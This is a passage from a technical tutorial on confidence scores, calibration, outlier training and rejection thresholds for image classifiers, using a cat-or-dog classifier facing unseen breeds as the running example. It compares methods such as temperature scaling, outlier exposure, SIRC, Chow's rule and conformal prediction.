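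A score could also respond only to changes that affect the classifier's answer. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, build one from two ingredients: how sensitive the classifier's output $f$ is to each small change in the input, and which changes would make the input more typical of the training distribution $p$. The score is

$$\Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)^\top \nabla f(x)$$

where $\nabla f$ is the list of sensitivities, $\Delta f$ measures how quickly those sensitivities themselves change, and $\nabla \log p$ points towards more typical inputs. Its average over the training distribution is zero. In one test, a network classified handwritten digits that were either moved sideways or rotated. Moving them hurt neither the accuracy nor the score, whereas rotating them lowered the accuracy and raised the score along with it.

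TASTE is attractive for a cat-or-dog classifier because its score should ignore a new breed unless the breed changes the answer, but its benchmark results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, it had the best AUROC averaged over all the kinds of shift (0.63, compared with 0.58 for softmax), but on the usual collections of unknown classes it had 0.76, behind softmax at 0.80 and energy at 0.85. It took about 120 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 6 for softmax. The benchmark appears to treat every shifted picture as one to detect, even those the classifier gets right, so it doesn't retest the finding that softmax is best at catching mistakes.

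The 2026 results therefore strengthen Averly and Chao's conclusion that the best score for unknown classes depends on the network and the kind of shift. Their conclusion about mistakes is based mainly on tests with pictures in new styles and conditions. It is a reasonable default for new breeds, but an engineer should check it on breeds left out of training.

### Correcting confidence after training

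With a constant $T$, temperature scaling changes the softmax to:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the beagle's logits become 1, 2.5 and 0.5, and its confidence falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. The answer stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest. Engineers choose $T$ by trying values on a validation set, a collection of labelled pictures kept out of training, and keeping the one with the lowest negative log likelihood (NLL):

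$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label of picture $i$. A correct label with a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 1% adds 4.6, so a few very confident mistakes can make up most of the average.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities. The networks may disagree about a borzoi even though they all fit the training breeds. If seven networks out of ten give "dog" 99% and the other three give it 10%, the ensemble's confidence in "dog" is 72%.

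*Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* tested both corrections on the cat-or-dog task with unseen breeds, using ensembles of ten networks. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | NLL, familiar breeds | NLL, unseen breeds | ECE, unseen breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.053 | 0.423 | 7.8 points |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.295 | 6.0 points |
| Ensemble | 0.033 | 0.286 | 5.5 points |
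| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.229 | 4.2 points |

Together, the two corrections reduced the NLL on unseen breeds by nearly half, from 0.423 to 0.229. This raised the geometric average of the probability given to the correct label from 66% to 80%. The NLL on unseen breeds was still seven times as high as on familiar breeds.

Temperature scaling brings a confidence of 90% closer to the actual share of correct answers, but it doesn't fix any mistakes. With two labels, it also leaves the pictures in the same order of confidence, because confidence still depends only on the gap between the two logits. A threshold of 90% after scaling therefore rejects exactly the same pictures as some higher threshold would have rejected before it. An ensemble can change the order, and it reduced the number of wrong answers by 8% on unseen breeds and 22% on familiar ones.

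An ensemble takes more computation because every picture has to go through ten networks. Li and Hoiem tried to avoid this with distillation, training a single network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. On unseen breeds, the distilled network had a higher (worse) NLL than one ordinary network with temperature scaling, even when they added unlabelled pictures to its training data. Averaging several passes through one network, with random parts switched off each time, was also slightly worse than temperature scaling on this task.

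#### Novelty-weighted scaling

A single temperature treats beagles and borzois alike. Li and Hoiem therefore tried giving each picture its own temperature, according to how unfamiliar it looked:

$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \cdot \text{novelty}(x)$$

The novelty score came from ODIN, an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs. The scores were rescaled so that the 5th percentile on the training images became 0 and the 95th became 1, then clipped to that range. $T_0$ and $T_1$ were chosen to minimize NLL on the validation set. The search usually set $T_1$ to zero, which reduces the method to ordinary temperature scaling.

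This is probably because the validation set contained only familiar breeds. The pictures with the highest novelty scores in such a set are oddly posed or badly lit beagles, and if the network is not especially overconfident about those, lowering its confidence only raises the NLL. A positive $T_1$ would help on unfamiliar breeds such as borzois, which the validation set did not include.

On the face task, where the unfamiliar examples were people of other ages, Li and Hoiem's method worked well when they tuned its two constants on a mixture that included unfamiliar examples. Its NLL was 0.297, compared with 0.328 for temperature scaling and 0.313 for a calibrated ensemble, both tuned on the same mixture. Li and Hoiem call this cheating, because the tuning data came from the same unfamiliar group as the test data. An engineer with forty breeds can avoid this problem by holding out five breeds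 for tuning and another five for testing. Temperature scaling would also benefit from this kind of tuning, since the best temperature for unfamiliar pictures was higher than the one chosen on familiar pictures, and raising it did little harm to the NLL on familiar ones.

### Training a classifier to be unsure

All of these methods leave the network's training alone. Another approach shows it outside examples, or outliers, during training and rewards it for being unsure about them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed an early version. The best-known form is outlier exposure, whose training loss is

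$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{be right on labelled pictures}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]}_{\text{be unsure on outliers}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. With two labels, an outlier adds 0.69 to that term if the network gives each label 50%, and 2.31 if it gives one label 99%. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities on outliers.

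The results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. In the 2017 paper, training a classifier of house numbers with everyday objects as the outliers raised the share of indoor and outdoor scenes it rejected from 46% to 100%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of house numbers. When a classifier of everyday objects was trained with house numbers as the outliers, it learned to reject nearly all house numbers, but the share of scenes it rejected fell from 14% to 10.5%. The paper argues that outliers work best when they lie close to the training data, because they then mark the boundary of the region that data occupies. In a two-dimensional demonstration, 100 outliers scattered over a wide area left large regions where the classifier was wrongly confident, while 100 placed close to the two classes removed those regions.

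#### Why familiar pictures in the outlier set can be harmless

Collecting outliers that contain no familiar classes takes work, and Choi and colleagues show that it may be unnecessary. They minimize confidence on unlabelled pictures like those the system will process in use, which include both known and unknown classes.

The argument depends on how the two parts of the loss interact. A picture from an unknown class appears only in the second term, so the best prediction for it is an equal split, or 50% for each of two labels. A known dog is subject to both terms. If it counts equally in the labelled and unlabelled sets, the probability of "dog" that minimizes the total is

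$$\frac{1 + \lambda/2}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value they normally use, this is 83%. The classifier is less confident about dogs than it should be, but any threshold between 50% and 83% separates them from the unknown pictures. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that if the training loss gets close enough to its minimum and the network's output changes smoothly, every known picture in the unlabelled set gets higher confidence than every unknown one. The same holds for pictures very similar to these. The proof assumes that the neighbourhoods of known and unknown pictures don't overlap.

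#### When outliers look like an unseen breed

Unseen breeds put that condition under strain. Suppose the unlabelled set contains borzois, and the network can't distinguish them from the greyhounds in its labelled training set. Let $r$ be the number of such borzois for each labelled greyhound, after allowing for the sizes of the two sets. The best probability of "dog" for all of these pictures becomes

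$$\frac{1 + \lambda r/2}{1 + \lambda r}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the unlabelled borzois lower the classifier's confidence on greyhounds, a familiar breed, to 83% when $r = 1$ and 67% when $r = 4$. If the network can tell borzois apart from its labelled dogs, its confidence on greyhounds is not lowered, but its confidence on borzois goes to 50% because no labelled picture counteracts the training that lowers it.

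An operator who wants borzois rejected may welcome that result, but if the goal is to accept them, the training has taught the classifier the opposite, and it would have been better to label those borzois as dogs. If the operator has decided that wolves are not dogs, wolves make good outliers because they are close to the training data. But they also resemble huskies, so training on them may make a classifier that has never seen a husky unsure about huskies as well.

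Choi and colleagues' experiments show how much harder the task is when known and unknown classes are similar. These results are for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, before and after confidence minimization, with softmax as the score in both cases:

| Unknown classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | Familiar accuracy before | Familiar accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other image collections | 0.70 | 0.99 | 73.9% | 71.2% |
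| The other 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 78.3% | 71.8% |

On the similar classes, the method lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and did not improve AUROC. When half of CIFAR-10 was tested against the other half, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81 and accuracy fell by about one point. None of these experiments used unseen sub-types of known classes, so the borzoi calculation above is a prediction from the theory.

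Lowering confidence on outliers need not hurt generalization if the outliers are well chosen. In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues used validation pictures that the classifier had mislabeled as the outliers. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 63.1% to 78.7% on tissue images from hospitals outside the training data. Much of that came from extra training on the validation set, which reached 57.6% and 72.8% without the outlier method, but the method added a further 1.8 and 5.9 points. Mislabeled pictures tend to lie between two labels, so this method lowers confidence there without treating a whole breed as an outlier.

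### The price in accuracy

Ordinary outlier exposure can reduce a classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted inputs. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with pictures of other everyday objects as outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unknown classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures by more than 10%.

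Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found the same problem in a range of methods. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, outlier exposure cut the share of unknown pictures that their CIFAR-10 classifier accepted (FPR@95) from 42% to 7%. Accuracy barely changed on clean pictures, from 96.1% to 96.0%, but fell from 87.4% to 72.6% on pictures with added noise. An engineer who measured accuracy only on clean pictures would have missed this drop.

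Even the smallest weight tested on the outlier term, 0.0005, reduced the acceptance of unknown pictures from 35% to 8%, but it raised the error rate on noisy pictures from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger reduced acceptance only to 5.6% and raised the error rate to 18.5%. A small weight is therefore the better choice, because it achieves most of the reduction in acceptance with a smaller increase in errors.

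#### Why sensitivity and robustness conflict

Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict with a theorem. It gives a lower limit on the classifier's average loss on covariate-shifted pictures:

$$\text{loss on shifted pictures} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\big[\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} - \log K}\,\big] - 2d$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier part of the training loss, whose smallest possible value is $\log K$. The quantity $d$ measures how differently the available networks can behave on shifted pictures and on unknown ones, and $C$ doesn't depend on which network the training produces. The proof has three steps:

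1. A low outlier loss means that predictions on unknown pictures are close to an equal split.
2. If $d$ is small, predictions on shifted pictures must be close to an equal split as well.
3. An equal split is far from the correct answer, so the loss on shifted pictures is high.

Similarity is again the important quantity for an unseen breed. The value of $d$ is likely to be small for huskies and wolves and larger for huskies and aeroplanes.

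The theorem is weaker than it looks, especially when there are few labels. It follows from the proof that $C$ is at most $1 - 2/K$ when every picture has one definite label. With two labels this limit is zero, and the loss can never be negative, so the theorem places no restriction on a cat-or-dog classifier. The theorem also concerns the loss rather than accuracy, and a classifier that gives "dog" 51% for a picture of a dog has a high loss but the right answer. The measured falls in accuracy are therefore better evidence for the conflict than the theorem.

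#### Separating two kinds of doubt

Their remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning, gives the network a second way to represent uncertainty. The network outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K$ that define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs a single set. The average probability of label $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the numbers, and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower.

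With two labels, the outputs (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give an average of 90% for "dog", but the standard deviation is 3 percentage points for the first and 9 for the second. A larger standard deviation can therefore show that little evidence supports the classifier's answer, even when the answer and the average confidence stay the same.

Training starts from a finished classifier. On the outliers, one term in the loss rewards a wider spread and another penalizes any change in the average probabilities. The system then takes its answer from the average and decides whether to reject from the spread. Here are the results on CIFAR-10, using a shrunken ImageNet as the outliers:

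| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Unknown pictures accepted (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, softmax | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy-based training | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Decoupled uncertainty | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Decoupled uncertainty kept all of its accuracy on noisy pictures and detected unknown classes almost as well as the best alternatives. Three rival methods accepted fewer pictures from unknown classes, but all three were less accurate under noise. With a different set of outliers, decoupled uncertainty had the lowest acceptance rate. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, rejecting unknown classes hardly conflicted with staying accurate under noise. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy pictures by only 0.1 points there, and it cut acceptance of pictures from unknown classes from 58% to 54%. Decoupled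 uncertainty cut acceptance to 49% and slightly raised accuracy on noisy pictures.

The claim to have both holds for the two things they measured. But they measured accuracy over all the noisy pictures, with no rejections, so we don't know how many correctly labelled ones a threshold would accept. This matters for unseen breeds. If borzois resemble the outliers, this training preserves the answer "dog" but widens the spread, so a threshold on the spread still rejects them. The label is then useful only if a reviewer sees it.

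### An extra class for everything else

Engineers can also add a "none of the above" label and train the classifier on examples of other things. This fixes the weakness of softmax, because the extra logit doesn't fall with the animal logits, so their overall level now affects the probabilities. Suppose the extra logit is always 2. For the beagle with logits 2, 5 and 1, the probability of "dog" is still 89%. For the aeroplane with logits −2, 1 and −3, the probability of "dog" drops to 26% and the extra label gets 72%.

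The network learns when to raise the extra logit only from its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

If a cat-or-dog classifier's extra "none of the above" class contains only vehicles and furniture, the classifier will probably label a wolf "dog". If the class contains wolves and foxes, the classifier may label an unseen dog breed with pointed ears and grey fur "none of the above", possibly with high confidence. A confidence threshold won't flag a high-confidence error, so it is harder to notice than a low score. The extra class makes most sense when the operator knows what other inputs will arrive, such as the rocks and leaves in Dietterich's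 insect samples. Li and colleagues give self-driving cars as a case where the unexpected inputs are different every time.

### What each choice favours

| Choice | Effect on an unseen breed | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Lower if the picture also fits another label | Generalization, with likely mistakes rejected |
| Maximum logit or energy | Lower if the picture matches its best label weakly | Rejection |
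| Mahalanobis distance | Lower score if the features separate breeds | Rejection |
| Temperature scaling | Same adjustment as for familiar breeds | Neither, with two labels |
| Calibrated ensemble | Less confident where the networks disagree | Generalization, with likely mistakes rejected |
| Novelty-weighted scaling, tuned on left-out breeds | Less confident if the picture looks new | Rejection |
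| Outlier exposure | Less confident if the breed resembles the outliers, and possibly less accurate | Rejection |
| Decoupled uncertainty | Keeps its label, but with a wider spread if it resembles the outliers | Generalization in the label, rejection at the threshold |
| Extra class | Goes to whichever examples it resembles most | Depends on the examples |

An operator who wants new breeds rejected can combine several choices that favour rejection, such as starting with a network pretrained on detailed classes and using a few left-out breeds as outliers. Accepting borzois while rejecting aeroplanes is harder, because no single choice does both reliably. Averly and Chao suggest combining softmax with another score, for example by applying one after the other, but they did not test this.

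For example, a rule could reject any of the invented pictures from the start of this section with a negative energy below 2 or a softmax probability below 80%. It would accept the beagle and the weakly matching borzoi, but reject the aeroplane for its energy and the cat-like borzoi for its softmax probability. Real scores overlap far more than these do. Li and colleagues tried adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores together. The sum helped some networks detect pictures of textures, but it had no clear advantage over the separate scores on plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD.

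## Setting the confidence threshold

The cut-offs in that last rule, 80% for the softmax probability and 2 for the negative energy, were arbitrary. An operator who can say how bad a mistake is relative to a rejection doesn't have to guess, because that ratio determines the threshold.

### Chow's rule

Let $c_e$ be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c_r$ the cost of a rejection, such as a reviewer's time. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average and rejecting it costs $c_r$. Accepting is no more expensive than rejecting when

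$$(1-p)\,c_e \le c_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

This is Chow's rule, after C. Chow's 1970 paper on errors and rejections. If the loss is 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, the threshold is 0.9. Accepting an answer with a 95% chance of being right then has an expected loss of 0.5, half that of a rejection, while accepting one with an 80% chance has an expected loss of 2.

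If rejecting an input is more than half as bad as misclassifying it, the threshold falls below 50%. A two-label classifier's confidence in its answer is always at least 50%, so it should then accept every input. This may well apply to a photo app that has no reviewer. If some wrong answers are worse than others, each answer needs its own threshold. For example, if a malware scanner's wrong "benign" is as bad as having to review 1,000 files, and its wrong "malware" is as bad as having to review 10, the thresholds are 99.9% for "benign" and 90% for "malware".

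Confidence can stand in for $p$ only if the classifier is calibrated on the inputs it will receive. If a rejection has a loss of 1 and an error has a loss of 100, the threshold is 99% and accepted answers should have an average loss of at most 1. At the error rate that Li and Hoiem measured above that threshold on unseen breeds, the average loss would have been 5.25, so rejecting all of those inputs would have been better.

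### An invented example

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier receives 1,000 pictures, of which 900 show familiar breeds, 80 show unseen breeds and 20 show neither a cat nor a dog (non-pets). Each wrong answer adds 10 penalty points. Each rejection adds 1, even if the picture is a non-pet, because somebody still has to look at it. The table gives invented numbers of accepted pictures, with the number of wrong answers among them in parentheses.

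| Threshold | Familiar breeds | Unseen breeds | Non-pets | Rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 882 (9) | 68 (8) | 10 (10) | 40 | 27 × 10 + 40 = 310 |
| 0.95 | 846 (4) | 52 (4) | 5 (5) | 97 | 13 × 10 + 97 = 227 |
| 0.99 | 720 (2) | 32 (2) | 2 (2) | 246 | 6 × 10 + 246 = 306 |

Of the three thresholds, 0.95 costs the least. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 rejects 57 more pictures, of which the classifier had labelled 43 (75%) correctly. That is below the 90% that Chow's rule requires for acceptance, so rejecting them saves money. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 rejects another 149, but the classifier had labelled 142 of those (95%) correctly, so accepting them costs less than rejecting them.

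Now suppose that the stream changes to 720 pictures of familiar breeds, 80 of unseen breeds and 200 non-pets, and that each threshold accepts the same share of each group as before. The costs become about 1,278, 793 and 608, so the 0.99 threshold now has the lowest cost. About 151 pictures now have confidences between 0.95 and 0.99, and only 78% of them have the right label. The classifier scores pictures as it did before, but a label with a given confidence is now much less likely to be right.

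The unseen breeds bear much of the cost of the stricter threshold:

| Threshold | Familiar breeds rejected | Unseen breeds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2% | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| 0.95 | 6% | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| 0.99 | 20% | 48 of 80 (60%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 rejects 20 more pictures of unseen breeds, 18 of which the classifier had labelled correctly. In the stream with 200 non-pets, the operator rejects these correct answers because aeroplanes and other non-pets get similar confidence.

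### When the scores overlap

In the example, a threshold of 0.80 accepts 85% of the unseen breeds but also half of the non-pets. A threshold of 0.99 rejects 90% of the non-pets but also most of the unseen breeds. The confidence scores for the two groups overlap, so any threshold low enough to accept most of the unseen breeds also accepts many non-pets.

A second score can separate the two groups if it measures something other than the choice between "cat" and "dog". The question is then how to weigh the two scores against each other. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best possible rule for a stream that contains both hard familiar inputs and inputs from elsewhere. It rejects an input $x$ when

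$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\big(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of the training data, and $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of inputs from sub-types the classifier was not trained on. The constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the penalties for rejecting an input from $P_{\text{in}}$ and accepting one from $P_{\text{out}}$. The left-hand side adds the uncertainty about which label is right to the uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the task. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, only the uncertainty about the label remains, and the formula becomes Chow's rule with $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$ in place of $c_r/c_e$.

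For the costs in the example and a share $\pi$ of non-pets in the stream, the condition for rejecting works out as

$$(1-\text{confidence}) + 0.9 \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > 0.1$$

Here are three invented pictures. The density ratio, $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$, is how much more typical the picture is of non-pets than of pets.

| Picture | Confidence | Density ratio | Sum with 2% non-pets | Sum with 20% non-pets |
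|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzoi | 92% | 0.05 | 0.08 (accept) | 0.09 (accept) |
| Unclear shape | 97% | 1 | 0.05 (accept) | 0.26 (reject) |
| Aeroplane | 99% | 20 | 0.38 (reject) | 4.51 (reject) |

The rule accepts the borzoi and rejects the aeroplane even though the aeroplane has the higher confidence. It also changes its treatment of the unclear shape as non-pets become more common, the same effect that moved the best threshold from 0.95 to 0.99.

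This depends on the borzoi having a low density ratio. If engineers estimate $P_{\text{in}}$ from photographs of forty familiar breeds, a borzoi may look unlike a typical pet and get a high ratio. The rule as Narasimhan and colleagues state it rejects any input that has no chance of appearing in the training distribution, whatever its correct label. An operator who wants borzois accepted has to estimate $P_{\text{in}}$ from a wider range of breeds than the classifier learned from.

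#### What familiar data cannot reveal

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reached the same kind of weighted sum from a slightly different starting point. They fix the share of familiar inputs that the system must accept, so the operator doesn't need to know the proportion of outsiders, which is usually unknown and often changes.

They also proved that no method that learns only from familiar data can be sure of getting close to the best rule for every possible distribution of outsiders, however much familiar data it has. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs might receive one stream of inputs contaminated with aeroplanes and another contaminated with wolves. The training photographs are the same in both cases but the best rejection rules are different, so the method cannot determine from the photographs which rule to learn. It needs either an assumption about the outsiders or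 some examples of them. Franc and colleagues suggest recording unlabelled inputs while the classifier is in use, which will include both familiar inputs and outsiders.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, built a combination that makes do with familiar data. They call it SIRC, for "softmax information retaining combination". With the softmax probability as the main score $S_1$ and a feature-based score as $S_2$, the combined confidence is

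$$C = -(1-S_1)\big(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\big)$$

The first factor is the doubt about the label, and the second increases that doubt if the features look unusual. One choice for $S_2$ is the negative distance to the tenth-nearest training picture in feature space. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of familiar pictures, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation.

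For a picture with an average $S_2$, the multiplier is 1.05, so a doubt of 2% becomes 2.1%. The multiplier rises to 2 when $S_2$ is three standard deviations below average, and to 8.4 when it is five below, where the same 2% doubt becomes 17%. A threshold that allows 10% doubt would accept the picture with the average $S_2$ and reject the one five standard deviations below.

The test used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The threshold accepted 95% of the pictures from those classes that the network had classified correctly. The table shows what else it accepted, and lower numbers are better.

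| Score | Misclassified familiar pictures accepted | Unknown classes accepted, average of ten collections | Closely related unknown classes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 52.1% | 41.3% | 59.7% |
| SIRC (softmax and nearest neighbours) | 52.3% | 32.6% | 59.4% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 32.6% | 68.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 35.7% | 80.3% |

SIRC rejected as many inputs from unknown classes as energy did, and caught mistakes about as well as softmax. Energy and ViM improved on unknown classes largely by giving higher confidence to misclassified inputs from known classes. This does no harm in a test of novelty detection, but it is a problem for an operator who bears the consequences of every error.

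The last column covers classes chosen for their similarity to the training classes, such as crickets for a network trained on grasshoppers. SIRC made almost no difference there, so it probably wouldn't help a dog classifier reject wolves. This might be useful with borzois, since a feature score that barely changes for a cricket may also barely change for a new breed, and SIRC then wouldn't cause the answer "dog" to be rejected. Xia and Bouganis didn't test this, because they define outsiders as inputs with no correct label.

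The best score also depends on the mix of inputs and how heavily each kind of error is penalized. When nearly all inputs were familiar, or mistakes on familiar inputs were penalized much more than accepting unfamiliar ones, the plain softmax probability had the lowest penalty of the scores compared. The other scores caught up as unfamiliar inputs became more common or accepting them was penalized more heavily.

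#### Adding or multiplying

SIRC multiplies the two doubts, so it accepts a picture with almost no doubt about its label, however strange the picture looks. If the classifier gives an aeroplane 99.99% for "dog", the doubt about the label is 0.01%, and multiplying that by 8.4 still gives less than 0.1%. The optimal rule adds the two doubts, so a high density ratio is enough to reject a picture. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC is therefore not optimal in general.

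Whether adding works better in practice depends on how well the second score estimates the density ratio. The comparison used a cost-weighted error, averaged over all rejection rates, on streams that were half outsiders. For a CIFAR-100 classifier receiving pictures of house numbers, the error was 0.205 with adding, 0.258 with SIRC using the same scores, and 0.307 with softmax alone. With ImageNet, adding gave clear improvements on five of eight collections of outsiders, but it did worse than softmax (0.378 against 0.325) on ImageNet-O, whose pictures were selected to fool networks.

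A version that learned the density ratio from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images did very well when tested on the same unfamiliar images. On photographs of places it scored 0.199 (lower is better), compared with 0.318 for the better of the versions trained without unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images in training came from a different collection, it could lose its advantage, and on house numbers it scored 0.289, compared with 0.205 for the simpler method.

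Franc and colleagues report larger gains. On the hardest unknown classes for an ImageNet classifier, their weighted sum had an average loss of 6.4%, against 14.3% for SIRC with the same two scores and 17.5% for softmax. But they estimated the density ratio with pictures from the same collection of outsiders they tested on. With scores that need no such pictures, the differences were smaller, and SIRC was sometimes the better combination. Someone running a cat-or-dog classifier who can't predict the outsiders should expect results closer to these.

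### Four ways to choose the number

Any confidence score needs a threshold to turn it into a decision to accept or reject an input. There are four methods for setting the threshold, and an unseen breed can undermine each in a different way.

| Method | What the operator needs | Where an unseen breed causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of familiar pictures | Familiar pictures | The 95% doesn't apply to it |
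| Chow's rule | Costs and calibrated confidence | Confidence may overstate accuracy |
| Left-out breeds as validation data | Costs and several spare breeds | It may be unlike the breeds left out |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled familiar pictures | It isn't exchangeable with them |

#### A fixed share of familiar pictures

Research papers usually set the threshold so that it rejects 5% of familiar pictures, as Su and colleagues did. The engineer doesn't need to estimate how harmful each kind of error is or collect pictures of unfamiliar breeds, and needs labels only if the 5% is calculated from correctly classified pictures alone. This method controls only how often the system needlessly sends a picture of a familiar breed to a reviewer.

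The method also does not adjust to changes in the stream. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.95 accepts 94% of familiar breeds, so the method would give a threshold very near 0.95. It would give the same threshold with 200 non-pets in the stream, at a cost of 793, compared with 608 for a threshold of 0.99.

#### Left-out breeds

Chow's rule uses confidence as it stands. An engineer who doubts that confidence is reliable on new breeds can measure the costs directly. An engineer with forty breeds can split them in the same way as for tuning a temperature:

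1. Train the classifier on thirty breeds.
2. Collect its confidence scores on new pictures of those thirty, on pictures of five breeds left out of training, and on a sample of non-pets.
3. Weight each group by its expected share of the stream, and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost.
4. Measure the cost at that threshold on the remaining five breeds.

The weights in step 3 matter because a validation set rarely has the same mixture as the stream. If half of the validation pictures show left-out breeds but the operator expects 8% in the stream, omitting the weights would give a threshold suited to a stream with 50%.

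Even with ten thousand photographs of the five left-out breeds, the engineer has tested the classifier on only five new breeds. Pictures of the same breed tend to succeed or fail together, so more photographs show more precisely how the classifier treats those five but reveal little about a sixth. If all the breeds are exchangeable, meaning that the borzoi is no more likely than any other to be the difficult one, the chance that the classifier does worse on the borzoi than on all five left-out breeds is one in six. To bring that chance down to one in twenty, the engineer would need to leave out nineteen breeds, and the classifier would have far fewer to learn from.

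After choosing a threshold, the engineer may want to retrain on all forty breeds. This will probably improve the classifier, but it also changes the confidence scores, so the threshold is untested on the new classifier. Training several times with different breeds left out shows how much the best threshold varies between runs. If it varies a lot, the engineer has reason to keep the classifier that was tested.

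#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers something that sounds much stronger, a mathematical guarantee that needs no assumption about the network. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Take $n$ labelled pictures that the classifier didn't train on, and give each a score for how badly its correct label fits. One minus the probability of that label will do.
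2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and find the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
3. For a new picture, output every label whose score is no higher than that.

With 999 pictures and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.3, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 70%. A system could accept a picture when its set has exactly one label and reject it when the set is empty or has several.

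The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label for at least 90% of new pictures. This rate applies to all pictures taken together, so the share of accepted answers that are right may be below 90%. The guarantee also requires the new pictures to be exchangeable with the 999, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. That condition fails when a picture of a borzoi follows 999 pictures of familiar breeds.

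The overall figure can hide failure on new breeds, just as a calibration error averaged over all breeds can. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach 90% by covering every seen sample while systematically failing on unseen ones. If nine in ten pictures show familiar breeds, the sets could be right for all of those and wrong for every borzoi. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found a milder form of this in medical data, where the standard method reached its overall target but fell short for several clinically important patient groups.

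Wang and colleagues restore the guarantee for streams where the mixture of groups changes. They use a second classifier to estimate which group each picture comes from, and set the cut-off from those estimates. Suppose a cut-off of 0.3 covers 95% of beagles but only 80% of huskies. For a picture that is two-thirds likely to be a beagle and one-third likely to be a husky, the expected coverage is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 95\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 80\% = 90\%$, so 0.3 is enough. A picture that is certainly a husky needs a higher cut-off.

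Their proof assumes that the stream is some mixture of groups that were already in the calibration data:

$$P_{\text{test}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k P_k$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ can take any values, so the theorem still holds for an operator who suddenly receives many more huskies. But the list of $K$ groups is fixed, and the theorem doesn't cover borzois, which belong to none of them. The second classifier can only represent a borzoi as a blend of greyhound and other familiar breeds. If borzois are about as hard to classify as greyhounds, the cut-off will still be about right.

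### After deployment

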